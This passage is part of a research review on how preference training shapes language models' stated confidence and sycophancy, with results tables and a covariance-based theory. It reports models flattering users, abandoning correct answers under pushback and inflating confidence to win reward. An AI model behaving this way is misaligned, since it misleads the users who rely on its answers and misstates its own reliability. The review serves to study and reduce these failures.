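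ECE can fall even when a model becomes more confident, because it measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. (If it isn't, the sum is an upper limit.) The last column below uses this sum for Llama:

| Task | Accuracy, SFT → PPO | ECE, SFT → PPO | Implied average confidence, SFT → PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
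| SciQ | 87.3% → 91.1% | 0.093 → 0.068 | 96.6% → 97.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 71.8% → 76.4% | 0.208 → 0.173 | 92.6% → 93.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 41.1% → 46.5% | 0.461 → 0.425 | 87.3% → 89.0% |
| Professional knowledge | 48.0% → 50.5% | 0.431 → 0.408 | 91.1% → 91.2% |
| Object counting | 48.3% → 49.1% | 0.505 → 0.508 | 98.8% → 99.9% |
| GSM8K | 12.2% → 11.0% | 0.861 → 0.884 | 98.3% → 99.4% |

Implied confidence rose on all six tasks for both Llama and Mistral. On the four tasks where Llama's ECE fell, accuracy rose more than confidence. This was clearest when Llama reasoned step by step on the GSM8K math problems. Its accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9% and its ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257, even though its implied confidence rose from 98.5% to 99.6%.

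However, the increases were less than two points on every task when the models answered directly. The SFT models' stated confidence was already between 87% and nearly 100%, even on tasks where half their answers were wrong, so most of the overconfidence was there before ordinary PPO.

A DPO version of Mistral showed much the same pattern. It scored 13.4% on Arena-Hard, compared with 9.2% for its SFT model. Its ECE rose on four of the six tasks, and its implied confidence rose on five and barely changed on the sixth.

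### Reward models prefer higher numbers

To find out why preference training might raise stated confidence, Leng and colleagues tested the models that supply the reward. One was ArmoRM, which Meng and colleagues had used to choose preferred answers for SimPO and other methods. Another was a DPO model, whose probabilities relative to its reference model work as a reward. The test used pairs of answers from RewardBench, with one answer in each pair known to be better.

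The researchers first checked that both models usually picked the better answer. They then added a random confidence score to each answer, either a low one from 0 to 3 or a high one from 7 to 10, with a prompt explaining the scale. This allowed three more comparisons:

- When the better answer had a low score and the worse one a high score, the models picked the worse answer much more often than before.
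- When both answers were the same good answer, they preferred the copy with the high score.
- When both were the same bad answer, they still preferred the copy with the high score.

The last comparison is the most damaging, since a reward model that favored calibration would score a bad answer higher when it came with low confidence.

Suppose an SFT model states high confidence on 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, so its confidence has an AUROC of 0.65. If the reward model gives high confidence an extra 0.5 points regardless of the answer and β is 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of stating high confidence by e⁵, or about 148. The model would then state high confidence on 99.8% of its right answers and 99.3% of its wrong ones, and the AUROC would drop to about 0.50.

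Something close to this happened in a second PPO run. The prompts in the first run had not asked for confidence scores, so the reward model had little opportunity to reward high ones. For the second run, the researchers added a request for a score to a quarter of the single-turn prompts and kept the ordinary reward model. Llama's implied confidence rose to at least 98.8% on every task. Its AUROC on SciQ fell to 0.50, from 0.61 after SFT and 0.65 after ordinary PPO. ECE was higher than after SFT on five of six tasks for both Llama and Mistral.

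That Llama model still had a higher win rate on Arena-Hard than the SFT model (13.4% vs. 10.0%), so a developer looking only at win rate would have seen an improvement. Leng and colleagues propose changes to the reward that reduce the problem.

Newer reward models have a weaker version of the same bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and measured how closely each model's preferred label tracked whether it had ranked the right answer first. The correlation was 0.35 for the best model and almost zero for the oldest. The best models' preference for confidence therefore depends partly on correctness, but far too weakly to train a calibrated chatbot.

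### Raters dislike hedging more than they like certainty

Most people never ask a chatbot to state its confidence as a number, so the words it uses to express confidence matter more. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked nine models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families questions from MMLU, using 49 different prompts. The models rarely expressed uncertainty unless the prompt encouraged it. When the prompt did more than ask the question, 20% of answers contained a phrase of certainty, such as "I'm confident", and 14% contained a hedge.

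The phrases gave some indication of whether an answer was right. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32%, where guessing would give 25%. But a user who trusted the confident answers would have been wrong almost half the time.

In the GPT-3 family, the base and SFT models hedged more often than they expressed certainty, and the RLHF model did the opposite. Llama 2's base and chat models differed in the same way, but that comparison can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of SFT.

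Zhou and colleagues looked for the cause in the preference data. Human raters did not favor strong claims of certainty, which were slightly more common in rejected answers than in preferred ones (2.95% against 2.72%). Hedges were also more common in rejected answers (5.02% against 4.47%). In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones.

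Hedged answers are more often wrong, so even a rater who cared only about accuracy would reject them more often. But a reward model trained on such data penalized hedging much more than the raters did. Its average score was 4.03 for plain openings, 0.82 for emphatic ones and −1.86 for hedged ones. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.89 gap between plain and hedged openings implies that a rater would prefer the plain one more than 99% of the time, a far stronger preference than the human data show. However, the test used openings such as "I think it's" with no answer after them, so these scores may not apply to complete answers.

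Fein and colleagues avoided that problem by testing complete answers, and they separated penalties for hedging from penalties for errors. A good reward model should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one last. All five models reversed the last two, scoring a plain wrong answer higher than the same answer with "I'm not entirely sure" in front of it. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

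Training against such a reward should mostly produce plain statements, which don't claim certainty but which readers treat as if they did. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities with only the opening of an AI's answer. Participants relied on the AI about 90% of the time whether the opening sounded certain or was a plain statement, but only about 10% of the time when it was hedged.

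In a separate version with 50 questions and feedback after each one, the AI gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 questions, then matched its wording to its accuracy. Participants averaged only 86% in the later rounds, while those whose AI had started by hedging on five correct answers recovered to 98%. The groups had only 25 people each, but the difference suggests that users adjust more easily to an overcautious model than to an overconfident one.

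A model could also use hedges consistently but differently from people. For example, it might always use "perhaps" when its confidence is 80%, even if a human reader would guess 50%. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets. For each phrase a model used, they sampled more answers, measured how consistently the model repeated the same claim, and averaged the results. They then used that average to predict the model's confidence in new sentences containing the phrase.

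For GPT-5, the predictions were off by an average of 0.11 on questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on questions from other datasets. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, at 0.08 and 0.12, but its phrases covered a very narrow range of confidence. For most models, the phrases ranked in a similar order across datasets, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When unhedged sentences were excluded, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Readers can infer from a hedge that this model's confidence is probably lower, but they can infer little more from which hedge it uses.

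### Trusting an answer because it is its own

Chat models are also more confident in an answer when it appears to be theirs. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed their six models a question, put a possible answer in either the model's turn or the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They did this for all four options of each MMLU question, so a model often had to judge an answer it would not have chosen.

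| How they asked | Extra confidence in "own" answers, average of six open models | Extra confidence, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" when asked if the answer is correct | 15.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 11.2 points |
| Words from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 22.2 points |

The effect varied a lot between models. For stated percentages, it was 35 points in Qwen3 30B and less than 2 in Llama 3.1 70B. The prompts used the words "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other, so some of the difference may come from the wording.

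The researchers suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence for it, since it would otherwise have given a different one. This would be reasonable if the model had chosen the answer, but here the researchers had supplied it and presented it as the model's own. The models' confidence ratings were also too high in total. Only one of the four options could be right, so the ratings should have summed to at most 100%. Average confidence summed over all four was between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared to be the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared to be the user's.

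Flattery would make a model more confident in the user's answer, so it can't explain this result. The experiment doesn't show whether preference training causes the bias, because the researchers didn't compare models before and after that step.

*Forward versus Backward* (2026) examines a related problem, whether a model notices its own errors. When checking its own solutions, the model flagged 67.8% of its errors before DPO and 44.7% or 46.3% after, depending on the training data. Accuracy also rose, so DPO may have removed the errors that were easiest to notice, but the model still flagged a smaller share of those that remained.

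### Stated confidence in current models

Tests of the leading commercial models measure how well calibrated their stated confidence is, but don't identify the cause. At least on ordinary questions, the models are better calibrated than the 2023 and 2024 studies would suggest.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, including some whose answers they could not know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% would give a Brier score of 0.188.

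| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| One human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident in all four categories of question, and its Brier score was much better than the earlier Opus 4.1's. But newer models did not always do better. Flash-Lite was one of the newest and did far worse than random guessing.

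Small open models are still overconfident. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers to math problems from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B. The models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses, and they gave the same few high values whether their answers were right or wrong. This is hard to train away because reinforcement learning can only reward a low confidence value if the model sometimes produces one.

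Among stronger models, calibration depends heavily on the task. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that when the same model answered questions from documents, it rated its confidence between 90 and 100 for almost all of its answers. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to estimate its chances of settling 100 open conjectures in geometry. Its estimates averaged 61.7%, but it succeeded on 10.3%.

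The conjecture result probably overstates the model's overconfidence about mathematics in general. The model chose only problems it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and choosing this way favors problems whose difficulty it underestimated. Even so, its estimates were less accurate than a constant forecast of 10.3% would have been, with a Brier score of 0.351 compared with about 0.092.

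Models can also err in opposite directions on the same task. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), they tried to name the author of a text, which is difficult enough that even the best of these four was usually wrong:

| Model | Average stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 17.5% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 22.3% | 14.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.9% | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 5% |

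Only DeepSeek was severely overconfident. Claude Fable 5.2 was underconfident, and it named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in 0.3% of its answers, compared with 3.3% for Gemini 4 Argon.

The kind of question may affect overconfidence more than the choice of model does. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) measured how far models' confidence exceeded their accuracy when they checked texts for false claims. The gap was 0.16 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.18 for GPT-6 Luna. Across the main group of judges, the dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the model for 15%. A model's calibration on trivia is therefore weak evidence of its calibration on legal or medical questions.

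## Does preference training make models more sycophantic, and why?

Preference training has made some models more sycophantic and others less. A sycophantic chatbot may be able to answer a question correctly but give a different answer to a user who believes otherwise. Preference training could teach this behavior because raters favor agreement, though only slightly. But many models already agree with users before preference training.

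### Agreement before RLHF

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave models a short biography followed by a question. In one item, a researcher named Mark says he values work on interpreting black-box models, then asks whether most recent work of this kind is on the wrong track. A model sides with Mark if it disagrees that the work is on the wrong track. The questions are matters of opinion, so a model that ignored the biographies would side with the user about half the time.

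Larger models agreed with the user's stated opinion more often, but RLHF made little difference. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the result as showing that large pretrained models already agreed with users and that RLHF neither increased nor reduced this. One possible reason pretrained models agree is that people who talk to each other online often share opinions, and a model that predicts their text learns the pattern.

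Later tests of base models gave mixed results. Yao and colleagues cite one that found sycophancy in Google's PaLM base models with 62 billion parameters or more, and another that found little or none in OpenAI's base models. So pretraining can produce sycophancy but doesn't always.

### How much do raters favor agreement?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023) looked for the cause of sycophancy in preference data. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH conversations on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. They then used these features in a regression to predict which answer the crowdworker had preferred. With the other features held equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs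 was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthful answers also had an advantage.

The team then tested 266 misconceptions by comparing a reply that agreed with the user to one that corrected the user. To make the agreeing replies persuasive, the researchers used a reward model to select each one from 4,096 samples. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still won 45% of the time.

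Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. They weren't the users who held the misconceptions, and they couldn't look anything up, so their mistakes probably came from being persuaded rather than flattered.

An answer that agrees with the user may also win because the user is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a model judge whether each user's claim was valid as well as how strongly each answer endorsed it. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable:

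| Type of claim | HH | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested factual claims | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement in HH comes from cases where agreeing was reasonable. Chatbot Arena looks worse because its largest gap in the table is on moral claims that the judge considered invalid. In Community Alignment, which samples raters from five countries to capture diverse values, agreement had almost no advantage overall. The two answers were equally agreeable in 40% to 70% of comparisons, depending on the dataset.

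*ELEPHANT* (2025) introduced tests of social sycophancy, which goes beyond agreeing with a user's claims to protecting their self-image, for example by validating their feelings or avoiding blunt advice. In 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets, the preferred answers were more validating and used more indirect language than the rejected ones, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. Raters seem to have liked a softer tone without rewarding every kind of deference.

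### From biased ratings to a biased model

A reward model that sometimes favors agreement does not necessarily make a language model more sycophantic overall. Sharma and colleagues tested this with best-of-N selection, which samples N answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. When they used Claude 2's reward model to choose from up to 32 answers, the chosen answers were less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

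But during reinforcement learning against the same reward model, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes about poems and to adjust its feedback on an argument to whether the user liked it. Both forms of sycophancy were already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training had contributed too.

The researchers also added a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation given to the reward model. Best-of-N selection with this request produced less sycophantic answers than selection with the ordinary reward model. So although the ordinary reward model sometimes reduced sycophancy, it did so by less than it could have.

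The best-known case in a released product came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. In a follow-up post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Small-scale tests had suggested that users liked the new version, though some expert testers had felt that something was off.

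The episode shows that a developer may soon have to withdraw a model that users preferred in testing. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish the effect of each. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) write in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that such accounts are consistent with preference training amplifying agreement but leave the mechanism unresolved.

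### Testing every stage of training

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models whose developers had released a version after each training stage: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion). SmolLM3's preference stage used APO, a relative of DPO. The other two models were trained with DPO and then RLVR.

The researchers used three kinds of test. In the first, a model answered a math or medical question, and a user then argued for a wrong answer, sometimes citing an invented paper. (In half of the trials, the user's claim came with the question instead.) The second used Perez's opinion questions, and the third used *ELEPHANT*'s requests for advice. Higher scores mean more sycophancy:

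| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Shares the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
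| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

The preference stage raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Across all nine, the average change was only 0.3 points. SFT raised social sycophancy much more, by at least 27 points in every model. OLMo 3's biggest increase in agreement with opinions came from RLVR, after the preference stage.

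The social sycophancy score is an average that hides larger changes in both directions. One part of the test uses posts from Reddit's r/AmITheAsshole forum in which commenters had decided that the poster was at fault. These are the changes at the preference stage, in percentage points:

| Response to a poster at fault | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the poster's feelings | −9.7 | +13.6 | −4.5 |
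| Avoids direct guidance | −3.9 | +18.1 | +15.7 |
| Accepts the poster's framing | +1.0 | −17.2 | −1.5 |
| Says the poster was not at fault | −27.5 | +2.2 | +3.9 |

OLMo 3's replies became gentler but also questioned the poster's account more often. That roughly matches *ELEPHANT*'s findings on preference data, where raters favored validation and indirect language but not acceptance of the user's framing. SmolLM3 became much less likely to absolve the poster. Its share of replies with no clear verdict rose by only 6.5 points, which explains at most a quarter of the drop.

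These comparisons don't fully rule out preference training as a cause of sycophancy. Developers often use answers from other chatbots as SFT examples, and those chatbots may have learned to please users during their own preference training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure this indirect influence, so their results show only that a model can be sycophantic before its own preference training.

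### A firm answer can hide sycophancy

Preference training tends to make a model more confident, which makes its answers harder to change. Suppose a base model prefers the correct answer to answer B by 1 point in log-odds, and a user who says "I think the answer is B" shifts it 2 points toward B, so it switches to B. If training increases its lead to 6 points and the same sentence now shifts it 3 points, it keeps the correct answer. The trained model would look less sycophantic if we counted changed answers, even though the user's opinion shifts it more than before.

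Yao and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to measure separately how far a model's preferred answer led the others and how much a user's claim influenced the model. They tested 13 versions of 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. Post-training made the preferred answer's lead about two to twenty times as large. When the user's claim came in the same message as the question, the released models usually changed their answers less often than their base models did, but the claim influenced them no less. All of the base models already gave a professor's claim more weight than one from a stranger who is usually wrong.

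The results were different when the user objected after the model had answered. The objection, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", gave no reason and named no alternative. The three base models that could be tested mostly kept their answers, but every post-trained version gave up correct answers more often than its base model did at the same level of certainty. Most released models gave up more than half of the answers they gave with low certainty, and between 6% and 52% of those they gave with the highest certainty.

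Naming an alternative answer had a stronger effect. When a user replied "I think the answer is B", the post-trained models changed their answers on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. When tested after each stage of post-training, OLMo 2 gave up all of its firmest answers. Qwen2.5's chat model behaved more sensibly, giving up nearly all of its loosest answers but only about a quarter of its firmest.

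The effect of preference training on this compliance varied by model. In OLMo 2, compliance increased with SFT, again with DPO and again in the final model. In Tülu 3, the SFT version was the most compliant, and DPO reduced compliance at every level of certainty. The same DPO stage sharply raised Tülu 3's win rate, so a model can win many more chat comparisons while becoming less compliant.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested many more models, with 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. They described an action, wrote the assistant's verdict that it was wrong or acceptable, and had the user either disagree or make a neutral remark. The neutral remark provides a baseline, because models also change their verdicts without any pressure. Near the end of its main pretraining, OLMo 3 changed its verdict after 46% of neutral remarks.

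In most lineages, models already yielded to pressure before post-training. User disagreement made OLMo 3 more likely to reverse a verdict, and this effect grew from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps, after developers added instruction data late in pretraining. In Apertus, a Swiss open model, the effect stayed low until supervised fine-tuning raised it from 10 to 27 points. The typical change from base model to finished model was 11 points, up in some lineages and down in others.

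This seems to conflict with the finding that base models mostly keep their answers. The setup may explain the difference, since Huang and Cai wrote the first verdict themselves, while Yao and colleagues let each model defend an answer it had chosen. Moral verdicts may also be easier to reverse than factual answers.

Preference training also helps determine which questions make a model give in to pressure, an effect that average scores miss. Huang and Cai tried to predict which questions would make the finished Tülu 3 give in. After accounting for how models answered without pressure, predicting from Tülu 3's own DPO version removed 85% of the remaining error, while predicting from a different chatbot trained from the same base model removed only 19%. Two models with the same sycophancy score can therefore fail on different questions, and testing one may reveal little about the other.

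### When does optimizing a reward increase agreement?

Shapira and colleagues derive an exact condition. Consider a prompt in which the user has stated something false, and let A be 1 if an answer endorses the false claim and 0 if it corrects it. Because the best policy under RLHF reweights the starting model's answers by e^(r/β),

agreement after training − agreement before = Cov(A, e^(r/β)) / Z.

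The covariance and Z, the average of e^(r/β), are both computed over the starting model's answers, so an answer that model never gives has no effect. (The paper's β is the reciprocal of the one used here, so its formulas look different.) Because Z is always positive, agreement rises exactly when it correlates positively with e^(r/β) under the starting model.

If the starting model agrees with probability p, the change can also be written as

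p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) among agreeing answers and m₀ is the average among correcting ones.

Suppose there are only two possible answers, the agreeing one has a reward of 1, the correcting one has a reward of 0, and β = 1. Then m₁ = e ≈ 2.72 and m₀ = 1. For a model that starts by agreeing 30% of the time, Z is 0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7 ≈ 1.52, and the change is

0.3 × 0.7 × 1.72 / 1.52 ≈ 0.24.

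Agreement rises from 30% to 54%. For a model that starts at 2%, Z is about 1.03 and the change is 0.02 × 0.98 × 1.72 / 1.03 ≈ 0.03, so agreement rises to 5%. The same biased reward therefore increases agreement much more when the model starts out unsure.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that confidence in the correct answer can effectively eliminate the problem, but this depends on the drift penalty. With β = 0.1, the one-point reward gap multiplies the odds of agreeing by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the model that started at 2% ends at 99.8%. Training rarely reaches this optimum, but starting with a confident model offers limited protection if the reward is biased and the penalty is weak.

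The average reward can also wrongly predict whether training will increase agreement. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while nine out of ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, unusually persuasive, scores 4. Agreeing answers have the lower average, 0.4. With light training, meaning a heavy penalty of β = 4, agreement falls from 30% to 28%. With β = 1, the persuasive answer dominates the exponential average and agreement rises to 50%, an increase that a developer who tested only light training would miss.

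### How rater bias gets into the reward

In the second part of the theory, the reward for agreement comes from the raters' choices. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can show which kind raters favor. If the Bradley-Terry model fits their choices, the reward model learns a higher average reward for agreement than for correction exactly when the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer in these comparisons are positive.

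Averaging the log-odds that agreement wins can give a different result from counting how often it wins. Suppose nine agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, and a tenth, which is absurd, wins 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of these comparisons overall. But the log-odds are 0.41 for each of the first nine answers and −4.60 for the tenth, so the average is about −0.09, and the learned reward is slightly higher for correction.

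A small bias in raters' choices can have a large effect on the trained model. In the HH comparisons where one answer was more agreeable than the other, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time. That preference corresponds to a reward gap of log(0.59/0.41) ≈ 0.36. For a model that agrees 30% of the time before training, optimal training with this gap would raise the rate to 38% with β = 1 and to 94% with β = 0.1. These figures don't forecast how often a model would agree with false claims, because agreement was often justified in the HH comparisons.

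Raters may favor agreement because it seems kind or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues therefore suspect that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as in Chatbot Arena. The 23-point gap for invalid moral claims in Arena fits this idea, but HH crowdworkers favored agreement slightly more than Arena users did on contested facts. The datasets also differ in many other ways, so nobody has properly tested the idea yet.

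### How often does the reward favor agreement?

Shapira and colleagues tested real reward models using factual questions to which they added a user's mistaken belief. Some prompts included a tentative suggestion such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", and others challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored all 128 with public reward models.

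The reward models gave agreeing answers a higher average reward than corrective ones on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was similar across datasets and reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer. The reward models therefore favored correction on most prompts, even though nobody had designed them to resist sycophancy.

The team next tested whether this gap predicted the effect of optimization. They split the prompts into those where the reward favored agreement and those where it favored correction, then applied best-of-N selection to answers sampled from an SFT model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the first group and fell on the second. The same reward model can therefore make a chatbot more sycophantic on some questions and less so on others, which helps explain why average scores often change little.

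The split came from answers written by a different model, so the result was not guaranteed. But the same reward model defined the groups and selected the answers, so this was a fairly easy test for the theory. The researchers also instructed the model to write 64 answers of each kind, whereas a real model might almost never agree with some of these errors. The 30% to 40% figure describes the reward models' preferences, not how often a trained chatbot will be sycophantic.

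A PPO-trained version of the model was more sycophantic than the SFT version over the full set of prompts, so the harmful cases apparently outweighed the helpful ones.

### Sycophancy from data that looks neutral

Sycophancy may also have sources other than rater bias. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study had answered correctly and responded to each answer with one of 11 objections, such as "Isn't that the wrong answer?" OLMo 3 gave up correct answers 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO.

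Yang and colleagues found that sycophancy rose by only 3.3 points between the same two versions of the model. In their test, users argued for a specific wrong answer, and the SFT model already gave in 60.5% of the time, so a further increase after DPO may have been harder to see. The two teams also used different questions, so DPO can look like a minor influence or the main one depending on the test.

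The DPO data contained almost nothing that looked like sycophancy. Only 11 examples (0.004%) had a user correcting a fact, and none showed a model giving in to a wrong correction. When exactly one of two answers endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time, so the dataset would easily have passed a check for rater bias.

The cause seems to have been the choice of models used to generate the training answers. For about half of the pairs, OLMo 3's developers used Qwen3-32B for the preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B for the rejected one, assuming that the larger model's answers would be better. But Qwen3-32B was also 22.5 times as likely as Qwen3-0.6B to give in to an objection. DPO trains a model to become more like the source of the preferred answers and less like the source of the rejected ones. OLMo 3 apparently picked up Qwen3-32B's tendency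 to give in as well, even though few of the training pairs involved objections.

Swapping the labels reversed the effect. The model's sycophancy rate was 12% before DPO. It rose to 35% when Qwen3-32B was the preferred writer and fell to 0.6% when Qwen3-0.6B was preferred, which shows that the direction of the change came from the data. Across 15 models trained with different pairs of writers, the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the result. Preferring the weaker writer is not a remedy, because it trains the model toward that writer's answers in general.

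The researchers could not find a small set of harmful examples to remove. They filtered out up to 60,000 pairs with a method that had worked for another unwanted behavior, but sycophancy hardly changed. Training on 75,000 or more randomly chosen pairs written by the two Qwen models reproduced the full effect.

KTO, SimPO and four other preference methods raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO did. SFT on the preferred answers alone raised it less than half as much as DPO, so the contrast with the rejected answers mattered. Yang and colleagues blame SFT partly because models see 7 to 43 times as many examples in SFT as in preference training. The SFT result here weakens that argument, because a smaller number of pairs can have a larger effect if the method learns from the difference between the answers in each pair. Preferred answers also scored higher than rejected ones in all three models'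 data on the team's own measure of sycophancy in the models' activations.

These findings fit the covariance formula, but they complicate the explanation based on raters. DPO's implicit reward covers every possible answer, including answers to prompts unlike those in the training data. If that reward is higher for answers that give in to an objection, the formula predicts more sycophancy, no matter why it is higher. Checking the preference data for flattery is therefore not enough to rule out an increase in sycophancy.

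### Can preference data avoid the problem?

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that collecting more comparisons can't fix sycophancy, because the fault lies in the kind of question raters are asked. When raters choose the better of two answers, they combine accuracy, tone, context and many other qualities into a single choice. Agreement tends to accompany the answers they prefer, so a model learns to treat it as a sign of quality. Cheng would instead ask raters what is wrong with an answer, since errors such as false statements can be checked one by one.

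The argument is right that collecting more data of the same kind has limits. The theory from Shapira and colleagues already assumes unlimited comparisons, and if the raters are biased toward agreement, the learned reward is too. But the theory also allows for raters who favor corrections, and if they do so strongly enough, the same training reduces sycophancy.

The experiments also contradict the claim that sycophancy is unavoidable. Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred less agreeable answers to invalid moral claims, and preference training made Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 less likely to abandon correct answers. Blank and colleagues also found a slight fall in Tülu 3's sycophancy with their own test. When they retrained it with the same prompts and method but on answers from the two Qwen models, its sycophancy more than doubled, so the difference came from the source of the answers.

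Some of Cheng's evidence for learning from errors is weak. The paper cites KTO as an example of the power of negative feedback, but KTO made OLMo 3 as sycophantic as DPO did. The paper also cites Sharma and colleagues to claim that Anthropic's use of written principles in training makes Claude less sycophantic than models trained mainly on human preferences. But in Sharma and colleagues' tests, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions when a user objected.

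Written principles can themselves reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus turn 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, into scoring instructions for a judge model. They chose values likely to cause trouble but didn't mention sycophancy in their request. For social harmony, Claude still instructed the judge to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

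The team trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO against each set of instructions, and against a second set that favored the opposite of the value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for models trained to show the opposite and 37.9% for models trained with a neutral judge. Training for the value produced more inappropriate agreement than training for its opposite for all 20 values, and the gap was still growing when training stopped. For 20 values picked at random, training for the value increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and decreased it in others, relative to training for the opposite.

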